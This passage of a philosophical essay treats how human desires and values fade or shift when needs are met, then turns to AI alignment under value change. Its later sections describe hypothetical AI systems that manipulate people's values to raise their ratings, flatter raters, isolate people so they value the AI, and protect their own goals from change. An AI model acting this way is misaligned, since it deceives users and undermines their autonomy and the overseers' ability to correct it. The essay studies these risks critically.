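Korsgaard's and Kagan's examples led to a different prediction, that people would feel a loss once nobody depended on their work, even if the work was as hard as before. Duminil-Copin's tears fit this, since his problems were still as hard to solve by hand. But he and his colleagues also lost the chance to be first, and younger mathematicians may lose their careers. Lee Sedol gave up a game that nobody had ever needed him to win, so losing first place can be enough to make someone stop. The mathematicians' grief is therefore weaker evidence for the need-based account than it seems. It also comes from a few prominent people in the first weeks after a shock. The number of students who begin mathematics doctorates in 2027 will be better evidence of whether people still want to do mathematics.

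The need-based account better explains how people defend their work. Kontorovich, on mathematics, and Herzog, on writing, praise the struggle mainly for what it does to the person who goes through it, and neither argues that the work is worth doing because it is hard. When they explain why the expert should still be there, they point to people who would miss her, such as a student who wants a human teacher or a reader who wants to know that a person meant what she wrote.

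## Aims and wants that end when they are met

The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio has probably seen an AI solve most of the problems he dreamed of, which gives him much of what he hoped for but leaves him less to hope for. An organisation can run out of aims in the same way, and a society can stop caring much about something it once desperately wanted. Whether this is a loss depends on how the desire ended.

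### Whether people can run out of wants

Thomas Hobbes thought people could no more live without desires than without their senses. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), he denies that there is any greatest good that would leave a person's mind at rest once she reached it. He describes happiness, or "felicity", as "a continual progress of the desire, from one object to another". His reason is that people want to be sure of getting whatever they will want later, not just to enjoy a thing once. Someone who has bought a house, for example, soon wants a good lock, and then some savings in case the roof leaks.

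If Hobbes is right, people would have new wants tomorrow even if an AI met every want they have today. But the AI might also guarantee that they could always get what they wanted, which no king or bank has ever done. People would then have no reason to keep locks or savings, or to do much of the striving that Hobbes describes. Their remaining wants would be for things they enjoy for their own sake.

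Arthur Schopenhauer thought that people would be miserable if they satisfied their desires too easily. In *The World as Will and Representation* (1819), he says that "a terrible void and ennui" comes over them when this happens, so that life swings like a pendulum between pain and boredom. He adds that once people had put all the torments in hell, they had nothing left for heaven except boredom. In a later essay, *On the Sufferings of the World*, he imagines a land of milk and honey where every wish comes true at once, and expects its inhabitants to die of boredom, hang themselves or start killing one another.

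This view is too gloomy because it treats pleasure as merely relief from wanting. Plato had already pointed out in the *Republic* that a smell can delight people who had not been longing for it, so someone whose wants were all met could still enjoy the smell of roses.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a more careful version of the worry in "The Makropulos Case" (1973). The essay discusses a singer in a Karel Čapek play who took an elixir of life and has been forty-two for three hundred years. She is bored, cold and indifferent, and she refuses another dose and dies. Williams says that *categorical desires*, such as the desire to finish a novel or see a child grow up, give people a reason to go on living. Most people want a comfortable bed, by contrast, only on the assumption that they will be alive to sleep in it. Someone whose desires were all like that would have no reason to stay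 alive.

Williams thinks an endless life would use up a person's categorical desires. If the singer's character stays the same, everything that could matter to someone like her will eventually have happened to her. If her character keeps changing, she will come to care about things that mean nothing to her now, and it is unclear why she should look forward to that.

John Martin Fischer replies in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994) that only some pleasures exhaust themselves. If a woman climbs a mountain to prove that she has overcome her fear of heights, she has no reason to climb it again. But people can return to music, good food, sex or prayer for ever, as long as they leave enough time in between. This is a good reply about pleasures, but it is less convincing about categorical desires, because many of them are for results that can be achieved only once, such as writing a particular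 novel. Fischer could answer that people also stay alive for things they can repeat, such as seeing their friends.

The singer took centuries to exhaust her desires because she had to pursue them at human speed. If an AI completed people's projects for them, they could exhaust theirs within an ordinary lifetime. People who live for results would be most at risk, such as a scientist whose main purpose is to cure one disease.

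Samuel Scheffler makes the more radical claim in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that people's confidence in their values depends on their having limited time. To value something is partly to give it priority over other things, and people need priorities because they can't do everything. An immortal could put off learning the cello for ten thousand years without losing anything, so it is hard to see how choosing to learn it now would show how much she valued it.

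One reply to Scheffler's argument is that an endless life would still contain opportunities that end. A daughter is six for only one year, and a father who spends that year practising the cello can never take her swimming at six, even if they both live for ever. Valuing something also doesn't always involve choosing it over something else. A man who is delighted by his friend's good news is not ranking it against anything. And the argument doesn't apply to a world where people can have anything they like but still die at ninety. They would be as short of time as we are, and might feel shorter of it, since they would have more to choose from.

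### Meeting a want and removing it

A thirsty man stops wanting water if he drinks a glass of it. He would also stop if a drug switched off his thirst, but only the water would give him what he wanted. An AI that tried to leave nobody with an unmet desire could satisfy people's desires or remove them, and in some cases it might find removing them easier.

It doesn't always matter if a desire disappears without being met. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes desires that are *conditional on their own persistence*. He might want to swim when the moon rises, but only if he still wants to by then. If he would rather stay by the fire then, he loses nothing by not swimming.

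Other desires have no such condition. Parfit also tells the story of a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise to refuse if he changes his mind. Parfit uses the story mainly to ask whether the middle-aged man could release her from a promise she made to the young one. The story is also a clear example of someone wanting a thing to happen whether or not he goes on wanting it.

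Parfit's distinction helps to show when the disappearance of a desire is a loss. Nothing is lost when a conditional desire, like the one for a swim, disappears. An unconditional desire is usually harmless to lose once it has been met. The Russian can stop thinking about the land with a clear conscience once the peasants own it. But if his desire fades while he still owns the land, then something has gone badly wrong by the standard he held as a young man, even though he no longer minds.

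Some people also want to go on wanting something. A man who loves his wife may hope to still love her in thirty years. If he became indifferent to her, that hope would fail, however contented he was, and getting everything else he wanted would not make up for it.

Parfit's distinction shows by whose standard a fading desire is a loss, but people still have to judge whether that standard was sensible. For example, a boy of six may insist that he wants to be a pirate whatever he thinks at forty, but nobody is obliged to help him become one.

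### A charity that outlived its disease

The American charity now called the March of Dimes is a clear case of an organisation achieving its aim. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) describes how President Franklin Roosevelt founded it in January 1938, as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to fight polio. Its president, Basil O'Connor, built up 3,100 local chapters and raised tens of millions of dollars, mostly in small gifts. The foundation funded Jonas Salk, who began developing a vaccine in 1951. O'Connor foresaw that a vaccine would end the foundation's original purpose, and told a colleague that he felt like the head of General Motors learning that his car was about to become obsolete.

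The foundation therefore started looking for a new purpose before it had achieved the old one. In early 1954 the polling firm Gallup asked 2,000 people what else they might support, and researchers at Columbia University interviewed another 1,000, along with 234 chapter leaders. The foundation's planner, Melvin Glasser, wrote 28 criteria for a new cause. One required the problem to threaten people everywhere and in every class, so that it would attract many small donations.

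On 12 April 1955 researchers announced that Salk's polio vaccine was safe and effective. In July 1958 the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis dropped the disease from its name and added arthritis, birth defects and other conditions to its work. Donations had begun to fall soon after the vaccine succeeded, and the new aims did not stop the decline, which lasted ten years. Donations began to recover only in 1965, after the foundation had handed arthritis over to another charity and concentrated on birth defects. They did not return to their 1954 level of more than $64 million until the 1980s. The charity's own history now describes its aim as the health of all mothers and babies.

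The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation while the vaccine was still new. In *Voluntary Associations*, an encyclopedia article, he recalls predicting in 1957 that the foundation would survive its success, because its volunteers had already turned it into "something other than a special purpose association". He connects this with what the sociologist Peter Blau called the *succession of goals*. An organisation that achieves its goals has to find new ones to motivate its members and justify its existence.

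Sills's account suggests that the volunteers wanted to defeat polio and also valued working together in a national campaign. The vaccine fulfilled the first value but threatened the second, so a campaign against a new disease could suit them. Many donors seem to have cared only about polio, so they stopped giving once it looked beaten, which is how a remedial value should end.

But it ended too early, because the vaccine did nothing for people whom polio had already paralysed. By 1959 the foundation's chapters in half the states were insolvent, and they owed hospitals about $7 million for treating polio patients. In 1960 O'Connor stopped paying for such care. Donors had given less after hearing that polio was over, even though people it had harmed still needed care.

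A single charity cannot show what organisations generally do. Sills says that few organisations achieve their goals in a clear-cut way. Some dissolve when they succeed, as the Sons of Liberty and the Committees of Correspondence, which opposed British rule in America, did after the revolution. The Townsend Organization, which campaigned for national pensions during the Depression, lost much of its membership as prosperity returned and private pensions spread, but it survived for a while by selling goods and providing recreation for the elderly.

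### Seeing more of what has become rare

The March of Dimes changed its purpose deliberately, but people can also widen an aim without noticing. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues tested this in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018) by asking Harvard students to sort a long series of examples into two categories. They gradually made one category rarer for about half the students in each experiment.

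In the first experiment, students saw dots ranging from very purple to very blue and said whether each one was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end. For one group, that share fell to 6% between the 200th dot and the 350th. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw the same mixture throughout did not change their judgements.

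Two more experiments used the same method with more complex questions. In one, students looked at computer-generated faces and said whether each person was a threat. In the other, they acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow proposed studies.

| Question | Students | Judgements by each | Target category at first | Target category by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this dot blue? | 21 | 1,000 | 50% | 6% |
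| Is this person a threat? | 48 | 800 | 50% | 6% |
| Should this study be rejected? | 84 | 240 | 33% | 4% |

Similarly, when threatening faces became rare, students began to see threats in faces they would earlier have called harmless. When clearly unethical study proposals became rare, they rejected more of the doubtful ones, such as a proposal to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. Separate raters had scored how ethical each proposal was, so the researchers could tell that students were judging similar proposals more harshly than before.

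In other versions of the dot experiment, students still widened the category of blue when the researchers told them that blue dots would become less common, and when the researchers asked them to be consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent students. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer of the borderline dots blue.

Levari and colleagues suggest that people who work to reduce a problem may not notice their own success, because they judge each new case against the improved conditions they have created. Daniel Gilbert told Medical Xpress (2018) that such people can't always easily tell when their work is done, and that knowing about the effect does not seem to prevent it.

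If the same thing happens outside the laboratory, some remedial values will expand to cover new targets as the old ones disappear. If an AI ended violence between children, parents might then worry about teasing as much as they had worried about punching. They would still hold the value and act on it, so it would not have lapsed in any sense that matters to the argument. But its target would have changed, and an AI instructed to end cruelty might never finish.

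These results may not extend to a society changing its mind over fifty years, because the students spent only a single session judging pictures and short texts. Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that a large body of research, mostly on visual search, finds that people miss a higher proportion of targets when the targets are rare. A baggage screener who hardly ever sees a knife may become less likely to spot one. People might therefore miss some rare evils while seeing others everywhere.

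Stretching a category is sometimes reasonable. Gilbert told Big Think that it helps in emergency rooms. A sprained wrist is always worth treating, but it can reasonably wait when the room is full of people with gunshot wounds. On a quiet night, a doctor should look at it at once. Similarly, parents who turn their attention from punching to teasing may have discovered a harm that they had been too busy to notice. They would be wrong, though, to think that children were no better off than before.

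### What people put first when they feel safe

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart (2007), in *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self‐Expression Values*, theorizes that security changes the priorities of whole societies. His *scarcity hypothesis* is that nearly everyone wants freedom and autonomy, but people give the highest priority to their most urgent needs. He adds that people's priorities mostly reflect the conditions they grew up in, so a society that becomes rich will change its priorities slowly, as younger generations replace older ones. The historian Ian Morris ties values to the way a society gets its energy rather than to security.

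Inglehart tested this in 1970 with surveys in six West European countries. The best-known version of his measure asks people to choose the two most important of four goals for their country: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting free speech. People who choose order and prices count as *materialists*, and people who choose the other two count as *post-materialists*. He reports in *Changing Values among Western Publics* that materialists outnumbered post-materialists twelve to one among people aged 65 or older. Among those under 25, who had grown up after the war, post-materialists slightly outnumbered materialists.

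A single survey can't show whether the young will come to resemble their grandparents as they age, but Inglehart's surveys over the following decades suggest that for the most part they did not. When prices rose quickly in the 1970s, both young and old moved towards materialist goals, but the gap between generations remained, and people moved back when inflation fell.

Critics have doubted whether the questions measure lasting values. In 1999 the political scientist Harold Clarke and his colleagues reported survey experiments in which replacing the goal of fighting rising prices with one about unemployment considerably changed who counted as a materialist. With the original wording, someone who was terrified of losing his job while prices were steady might choose free speech, and so appear to take his security for granted.

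A more basic problem for this argument is that Inglehart's questions ask people to rank goals, and a ranking doesn't show how much they value each one. Suppose a mother rates economic security nine out of ten and free speech eight, while her daughter rates security nine and free speech ten. The mother would rank security first and the daughter would rank free speech first, so their answers would show a change between generations even though they value security equally.

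More recent evidence fits the scarcity hypothesis but doesn't solve this problem. The seventh wave of the World Values Survey, combined with a European survey, covered 100 societies. According to Democracy Digest's *World Values Survey confirms democracy’s long-term, but fragile appeal*, it found that people everywhere want free choice, but those who grew up feeling unsure of survival don't make it their top priority. Comparing societies cannot prove that insecurity is the cause, since poor and rich societies differ in many other ways.

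The theory also implies that priorities should shift back if people become less secure. In his later work Inglehart argued that this was happening in rich countries, and that growing economic insecurity had helped authoritarian populist parties. Votes for these parties are weak evidence that individuals have changed their values, because in many countries older people have been more likely to support them, and by Inglehart's own account older people had different priorities to begin with. The swings during the inflation of the 1970s are better evidence, because the same generations moved in both directions.

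Those swings suggest that when people feel secure, they mostly care less about security but still think it valuable. In daily life this can look like no longer valuing it, because someone who never thinks about clean water behaves just like someone who sees nothing good in it. But if asked, the first person would say that clean water matters, and, like the owners of Bostrom's full fridges, would care about it again as soon as it ran out.

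Caring less can still do harm if people's concern is part of what keeps them safe. Polio stays away only while parents keep vaccinating their children, and parents who have never seen the disease may not bother. They value their children's health as much as parents did in 1954, and would care about polio again if it came back, but by then some children would be paralysed. A superintelligence might keep people safe without their having to think about it. They would then depend on it to continue, and would have lost the habit of checking that it did.

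## An AI that learns human values while changing the world

A woman who no longer worries about polio still loves her children, but she will say and do different things for them. An AI that learns its aims from what people say and do has to account for such changes. This is harder if the AI's own work ended her worries. People's original descriptions of what they wanted may no longer fit the world the AI has made, and what they want may also have changed.

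### Words that no longer fit

Developers mostly teach an AI about human values by writing principles for it or by training it on people's judgements of its answers, and they do much of this before the AI has changed anything. In *The Specification Trap*, Austin Spizzirri argues that any fixed statement of values will fit badly in situations that the AI itself creates, because the AI cannot tell in advance which features of those situations will matter. Spizzirri calls this the "extended frame problem". The original frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is how a reasoning machine can tell what an action will change and what it will leave alone.

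Suppose developers train an AI to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later it becomes able to produce clear, convincing explanations that have little to do with how it reached its answers. It still fits the definition its developers trained for, but it may no longer have the quality that made them want transparency. Similarly, people's consent can stop reflecting free choice if an assistant cultivates their trust because trusting users are easier to assist.

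Spizzirri distinguishes this from ordinary distributional shift, in which an AI encounters situations unlike those in its training. Developers can in principle correct for that by collecting new examples, but Spizzirri thinks this won't help when a concept splits, because the people who supply the examples still use the old concept.

The distinctions are probably less new than this suggests. Politicians gave clear explanations that weren't their real reasons long before computers existed, and courts have long set aside gifts made under the undue influence of someone the giver trusted. AI changes how often such distinctions matter. If nearly every clear explanation in the training examples was also honest, the examples cannot show whether people cared about clarity or honesty. But people can say which they meant once they notice the problem.

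Medicine faced a similar problem with the concept of death. For most of history, a person whose brain stopped working soon stopped breathing, and then her heart stopped, so nobody had to decide which of these events was her death. In the middle of the twentieth century, ventilators made it possible to keep her breathing and her heart beating after her brain had stopped working. Doctors and legislators argued for years about whether such a person was dead, and many countries have since revised their definition of death to include the permanent loss of brain function. An AI that had learned the concept in 1930 and then stopped learning would have been of no use in that debate. This supports Spizzirri's main conclusion that problems start when a statement of values can no longer be revised.

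The problem is harder when an AI discovers that a concept matches nothing at all. Peter de Blanc posed this problem formally in a 2011 paper on "ontological crises". An agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world, so if the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, mentions people who care about what happens to ghosts. An AI that finds out there are no ghosts cannot do what these people ask, but it might still serve a concern behind the request, such as respect for the dead.

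### Faithful service to ants

Conitzer worries mainly about concepts that work well enough but are too limited. Nobody can give an example of an option that humans could never think of, so he imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests. These humans do what the ants would want, as the ants' own concepts define it. He tells the story through seven short memoirs of ant-aligned humans.

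In the first memoir, humans skilfully build bridges for the ants' colonies and spear anteaters, but they never study anything else. When a disease strikes, they don't know what to do, and colonies collapse. In other memoirs, humans have more freedom. Those allowed to study in their spare time identify the disease as a fungus, but they still do only the jobs that ants understand. Those allowed only to pass on information can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain infection to them. Those allowed to act on their theories in ways the ants would recognise steer infected ants away from the colony, but they aren't allowed to develop an antifungal, and many colonies still die.

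Looser instructions cause other problems. Humans who have learned to seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters farm them so that they can release them beside the ant colonies and spear them. Humans who must never alter an ant hill, but may do almost anything else, fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, which stay on Earth. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides, after some controversy, that they would want a few ants to travel at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand such an option would have to be different from actual ants.

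The fungus is the strongest part of the argument, because saving the colonies would have been good for the ants on almost any view. The restrictions that kept humans faithful to the ants' concepts also stopped humans from saving them. But people have an advantage over ants, because they can judge much of what they want from a superintelligence by its results, without understanding the means. A patient who doesn't know what a bacterium is can still ask for a cure and take the tablets, because she knows what it is to get better. People lose this advantage when the results are strange too, as they are for the fast-travelling ants.

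Conitzer also considers whether people could learn to understand anything important, given language, culture and some help from AI. He finds this more plausible than the idea that human intelligence is already close to the limit, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of it. He points out that people still have little intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century of studying it.

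### The loop

Even if every concept kept its meaning, people could come to want different things. Großmann counts this among three problems in specifying what an AI should aim at. Developers have to decide what the target should be, find out what people want, and cope with changes in the target. Großmann uses the term *performative target shift* for changes that the AI itself causes. For example, people who deal with AI systems every day might gradually become more willing to let them act on their own.

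The process is a loop in which the AI's actions change people's circumstances, the new circumstances change what people value, and the AI learns the new values and acts on them. Much simpler systems already have effects of this kind. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which altering what people saw in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. It also cites a study in which people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 American election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Moods and political attitudes are not deep values, so we can infer little from these results about how far the loop could go.

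One response is to keep updating the AI as human values change. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) propose that a superhuman AI should break each hard task into pieces small enough for a human-level AI to solve and judge. Developers would regularly retrain the human-level AI as people's values changed. This is a sensible way to handle changes that the superhuman AI didn't cause. But if the superhuman AI's own work has changed people's values, retraining the human-level AI only teaches it the new values, without showing whether the change was good.

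Mai and colleagues acknowledge that parts that are each good can combine badly. In their example, an AI looking for one restaurant to suit a group books every restaurant that anyone likes before checking which one they all like. Similarly, the judge might approve shortening each queue, although nobody had considered whether they wanted a life without waiting.

Many AI researchers expect a capable AI to protect its own goals from change, because an AI whose goals changed would be less likely to achieve its current ones. But this would not protect people's values if the AI's goal were to satisfy whatever values people have, because that goal stays the same even if those values change. The AI could even achieve its goal more fully if people became easier to please.

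### Three plans

An AI's choice of plan can depend on which values it counts. In an invented example, an AI can keep the delays in people's lives, remove them, or keep them and persuade people to love waiting. It predicts how people would rate each plan out of ten, both by the values they hold today and by those they would hold after living under that plan.

| Plan | Rating by today's values | Rating by later values |
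|---|---|---|
| Keep delays | 5 | 5 |
| Remove delays | 4 | 8 |
| Keep delays and persuade people to love waiting | 3 | 10 |

People today rate a plan to remove delays at 4 because they slightly prefer a life that calls for some patience. After a few years without delays, they would care more about speed and less about patience, and would rate the same plan at 8. If the AI instead persuaded people to love waiting, they would rate that plan at 10 because they would be surrounded by something they loved.

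If the AI goes by today's values, it keeps the delays, because 5 is higher than 4 or 3. People who would have been glad to lose the delays never find that out. If it goes by later values, it chooses persuasion, because 10 is higher than 8 or 5. A cautious designer might therefore let the AI change things only if people would approve by both their present and later values. But then it can't change anything, because both of the other plans are worse than keeping the delays by today's values.

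Averaging the two ratings doesn't help much. With equal weights, persuasion still scores highest, at 6.5, against 6 for removing delays and 5 for keeping them. Removing delays comes first only if today's values get between two-thirds and three-quarters of the weight. At 70%, for example, it scores 5.2, persuasion scores 5.1 and keeping delays scores 5. Nothing about these people gives a reason to choose 70%. Averaging also requires a 10 from people who love waiting and an 8 from people who love speed to be on the same scale, which is doubtful.

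### Eight rules for changing people

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the problem in general. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step and tries to collect as much reward as it can. In the usual model the reward function, which scores each step, never changes. Their version, the *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, has five parts:

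- **S**, the states the world can be in.
- **Θ**, the cognitive states a person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- **A**, the actions open to the AI.
- **T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)**, the probability that action a, taken in world state s with the person in state θ, leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′.
- **R<sub>θ</sub>(s, a, s′)**, the score that the person gives to a step when she is in cognitive state θ.

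T represents the loop, because it lets one action change both the world and the person who will judge it. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single way of acting is best by every reward function the person could come to have. The choice among the three plans is normatively ambiguous because keeping delays is best by today's values, but people who had grown used to speed would prefer not to have them.

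In one of the paper's examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he hates this and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further showing at +100. If the AI scores each moment by Bob's values at that moment, its total is zero after two steps and positive from the third, so it will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

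Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which values count. The last column of this table applies each rule to the three plans.

| Rule | Values that count | Choice among the three plans |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each moment, the person's values at that moment | Persuasion, if the time afterwards is long enough |
| Final reward | The values she ends up with | Persuasion |
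| Initial reward | The values she starts with | Keep delays |
| Natural shifts reward | The values she would have had at each moment without the AI | Keep delays, if her values would not otherwise have changed |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her values at each moment, but the AI must leave them to develop as they would have without it | Keep delays |
| Myopic reward | Her present values, looking only one step ahead | Depends on the first step |
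| Privileged reward | One set of values that somebody has picked as the right one | Depends on which set |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values she could come to have, each of which must favour the plan at least as much as doing nothing | Keep delays |

"UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. If several plans pass that test, the AI must choose one that cannot be made better by one set of values without becoming worse by another. None of the eight rules reliably leads the AI to remove the delays unless somebody picks a privileged set of values that favours removing them.

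Developers already use methods that resemble some of these rules. Training recommender systems to maximise clicks over time is close to real-time reward. Chatbots are usually trained on people's ratings of finished answers, which is close to final reward. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chatbots flatter people, since the training rewards a chatbot for satisfying the rater no matter how it does so.

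Initial reward, which scores an AI by people's original values, looks safer because the AI gains nothing directly by changing those values. But it can still change people. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet, and keeps encouraging him even though he hates it.

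Limiting how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem either. An AI that looks only one step ahead has no time to benefit from slow persuasion, but it will offer people clickbait, which they enjoy at first before losing faith in its recommendations. Planning further ahead leads the AI to avoid clickbait, but also gives it time to benefit from converting Bob.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either risks influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the AI often can't act. They tested these rules on small invented cases, so a good rule may still exist. But they also gave the AI perfect knowledge of what people value and how that will change, and a real AI would know less. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it.

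Several of the rules compare what the AI does with what would have happened without it. What would have happened is hard to estimate even for one user of one app. If a superintelligence had remade the economy, estimating what people would otherwise have valued forty years later would be close to guesswork. It would be easier to use the values people held just before the superintelligence arrived, because they would have left plenty of records. But those people would never have thought about many of the choices that came afterwards.

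A softer rule would let values change but penalize the AI if they moved far from that starting point. This would permanently give extra weight to one generation's views, including its prejudices. But without any such limit, values could drift very far, especially if people also began to edit their genes or connect their brains to machines.

Kanwal and Tran build on this model but think ParetoUD would too often recommend doing nothing. They think influencing people's preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. They want an AI to pursue people's well-being within limits on how it may change them. One limit concerns conflict between a person's different kinds of preference. For example, a man may want to earn more for his family, but working longer hours may undermine his commitment to them. Another limit, *reflective endorsement*, restricts how dissatisfied people may be when they look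 back and judge what happened by the preferences they have at the end.

If an AI persuaded people to love waiting, they would look back with complete satisfaction, so the test of reflective endorsement alone cannot rule out such persuasion. Kanwal and Tran also aim to protect against manipulation, but whether that protection would cover this case depends on what counts as manipulation.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

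Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express what people think of being influenced. For example, someone might be equally content whether an AI persuaded her to love waiting or she grew used to fast service, but mind the persuasion much more. Nora Ammann's work on value change starts from differences like this. According to *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, alignment has to address both the risk that an AI changes people's values illegitimately and the risk that it prevents legitimate changes.

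Ammann thinks the legitimacy of a change in values depends on how it comes about, and a legitimate change need not be an improvement. Suppose a man suspects that he is missing something in jazz and listens to it for weeks until he loves it. A woman also comes to love jazz, but through a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to instill that love in its members. The man directed the change himself and could have stopped whenever he liked. Someone whose video app keeps showing him jazz until he is obsessed falls somewhere between the two. Ammann considers self-determination of the kind the man had an important part of legitimacy, though not a full account of it.

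The risk of blocking legitimate change is easier to overlook, because an AI that blocks it may seem merely obedient. If an assistant suggests hobbies based only on a man's existing tastes, he may never discover new ones. Ammann connects this risk with *value collapse*, in which people express a value as a simple measure and then stop noticing what the measure leaves out. For example, a school that judges learning by grades may lose sight of curiosity, and an AI that was very good at raising grades would make this worse.

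The three-plan example shows both risks. An AI that judges the plans only by people's later values will choose persuasion, which may well be illegitimate. If it uses only today's values instead, it will keep the delays, which may stop people from learning from experience that they prefer a faster life.

### Changing people by changing their circumstances

Persuading people to love waiting just so that they will rate the result highly is plainly manipulation. Removing the delays is a less clear case, because nobody tries to persuade anyone and people's values change because their lives have changed. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, the AI influences people in both cases, because their values develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing. But influence in this sense also includes teaching someone to read. Central heating has probably made people less willing to sleep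 in a cold bedroom, and nobody considers installing it manipulation.

The plumber put in the heating because his customers wanted to be warm, and he would have done so even if it hadn't changed their values. Suppose instead that an AI wants people to value its company, so it designs blocks of flats in which neighbours never meet. The residents grow lonely and begin to treasure their conversations with it. Although the AI told no lies and made no arguments, it manipulated them by secretly choosing the design for its effect on what they would value. A useful test is whether the AI would have made the same change if it had expected people's values to stay as they were.

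Removing the delays in the invented example looks worse by this test than it did at first. People today rate removing them at 4 and keeping them at 5, so the AI's only reason to remove them is that people's values will change. If people had rated removal at 6, the AI would already have had a good reason, and the change in values would have been a side effect. Many real improvements are probably like this second case, since people who ask for faster service usually want it already.

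Even in the example, the AI could tell people what it expects to happen to their values and let them choose. People who decide to have a child often expect to care about different things afterwards, but they are not manipulating themselves.

A side effect can still be serious. If an AI foresees that people will lose their patience, it bears some responsibility when they do, just as a council does when it approves a bypass knowing that shops will close. People may also be unable to go back. A man who dislikes what jazz is doing to him can stop listening to it, but he cannot return on his own to a world of queues and letters that everyone else has left. So a change in circumstances can fail to meet Ammann's standard of self-determination even if nobody manipulates anyone.

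That standard is harder to apply across generations. Inglehart's surveys suggest that societies change their priorities mostly as younger people replace older ones. A girl born after the delays have gone never learned to value patience, so there is no change in her values to assess. Parents have always shaped their children's values without asking them, and no child could grow up otherwise, so it is hard to argue that an AI wrongs her just by affecting the world she grows up in. But if it shaped that world to make her easy to please, it would wrong her, even though she had no earlier values to override.

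## Whether deeper values stay the same

A girl born after delays have disappeared may never learn to value patience, but it could still be true that she ought to wait calmly if she ever has to wait. This suggests the strongest reply to the argument, which is that a superintelligence would change only how people apply their values. Similarly, a family that moves from Norway to Egypt replaces its wool clothes with linen, but its members still want to be comfortable.

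### Values with an "if" in them

The simplest version of this reply is the conditional reading, which reduces the value of patience to the rule that people should wait calmly when they have to wait. This rule still holds in a world without waiting, where nobody breaks it, just as using the stairs in a fire is good advice even if the building never burns. The conditional reading shows how a value can remain correct, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on the value, admire it or understand it.

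This kind of stability is trivial, because any value can survive any change if we state it with enough conditions. Someone who believes in bowing to dukes, for example, can say that the rule "when you meet a duke, bow" still holds when there are no dukes left.

The conditional reading also doesn't explain the sense of loss. The father whose children no longer need his cooking misses something, even though it is still true that he should feed them if they are hungry. Nobody in a fireproof building misses having a reason to take the stairs. A conditional rule covers what to do when a condition holds, but not whether it is good for the condition to hold. Someone who never makes a promise obeys the rule against breaking promises as perfectly as someone who makes hundreds and keeps them all. If the second life contains something good that the first lacks, there is more to the value of promising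 than that rule.

The father may only be nostalgic, like people who miss steam trains. If he isn't, something deeper must explain why he cared about the rule, and it might not depend on any condition. The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that a principle that depends on facts always rests on a deeper principle.

### Cohen's chain

Cohen made the argument in "Facts and Principles" (2003) and later included it in a book. By a principle he means a general directive about what people ought or ought not to do. A fact, as *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)* (2009) explains, is any other truth that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. The argument has three premises, which Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, sets out:

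1. If a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
2. The explanation relies on a more basic principle, which a person could still accept if she stopped believing the fact.
3. The more basic principle may rest on a fact too, but the series of explanations does not go on for ever.

The series ends with a principle that rests on no fact, because if it ended with a fact, someone could still ask why that fact matters. Cohen supports premise 3 by arguing that few people will think there are infinitely many principles, and that someone who could never finish explaining why she holds a principle would not know why she holds it. He expects the series to take only a few steps.

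In Cohen's example, a woman thinks people should keep their promises because others can safely pursue their projects only if promises are kept. This fact matters to her because she thinks she should help people pursue their projects, and she would think so even if keeping promises didn't help them. She may think this because people can't be happy without projects of their own. If so, she also believes that people's happiness is worth promoting, and she may not base that belief on any fact.

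The same questions work for patience. Suppose a woman thinks she should wait calmly for people who are slower than she is.

- She thinks so because hurrying people makes them anxious. This supports her principle only if she also thinks she shouldn't make others suffer for her own convenience.
- She may think that because other people's suffering feels as bad to them as hers does to her. This supports her second principle only if she thinks that equally bad suffering deserves equal concern, and here she may have nothing further to say.

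If an AI helped everyone keep up with her, she would no longer have a reason to wait, but she would keep the principles that had made her wait. She could still apply those principles, for instance by telling the AI not to rebuild her kitchen while the neighbours are asleep.

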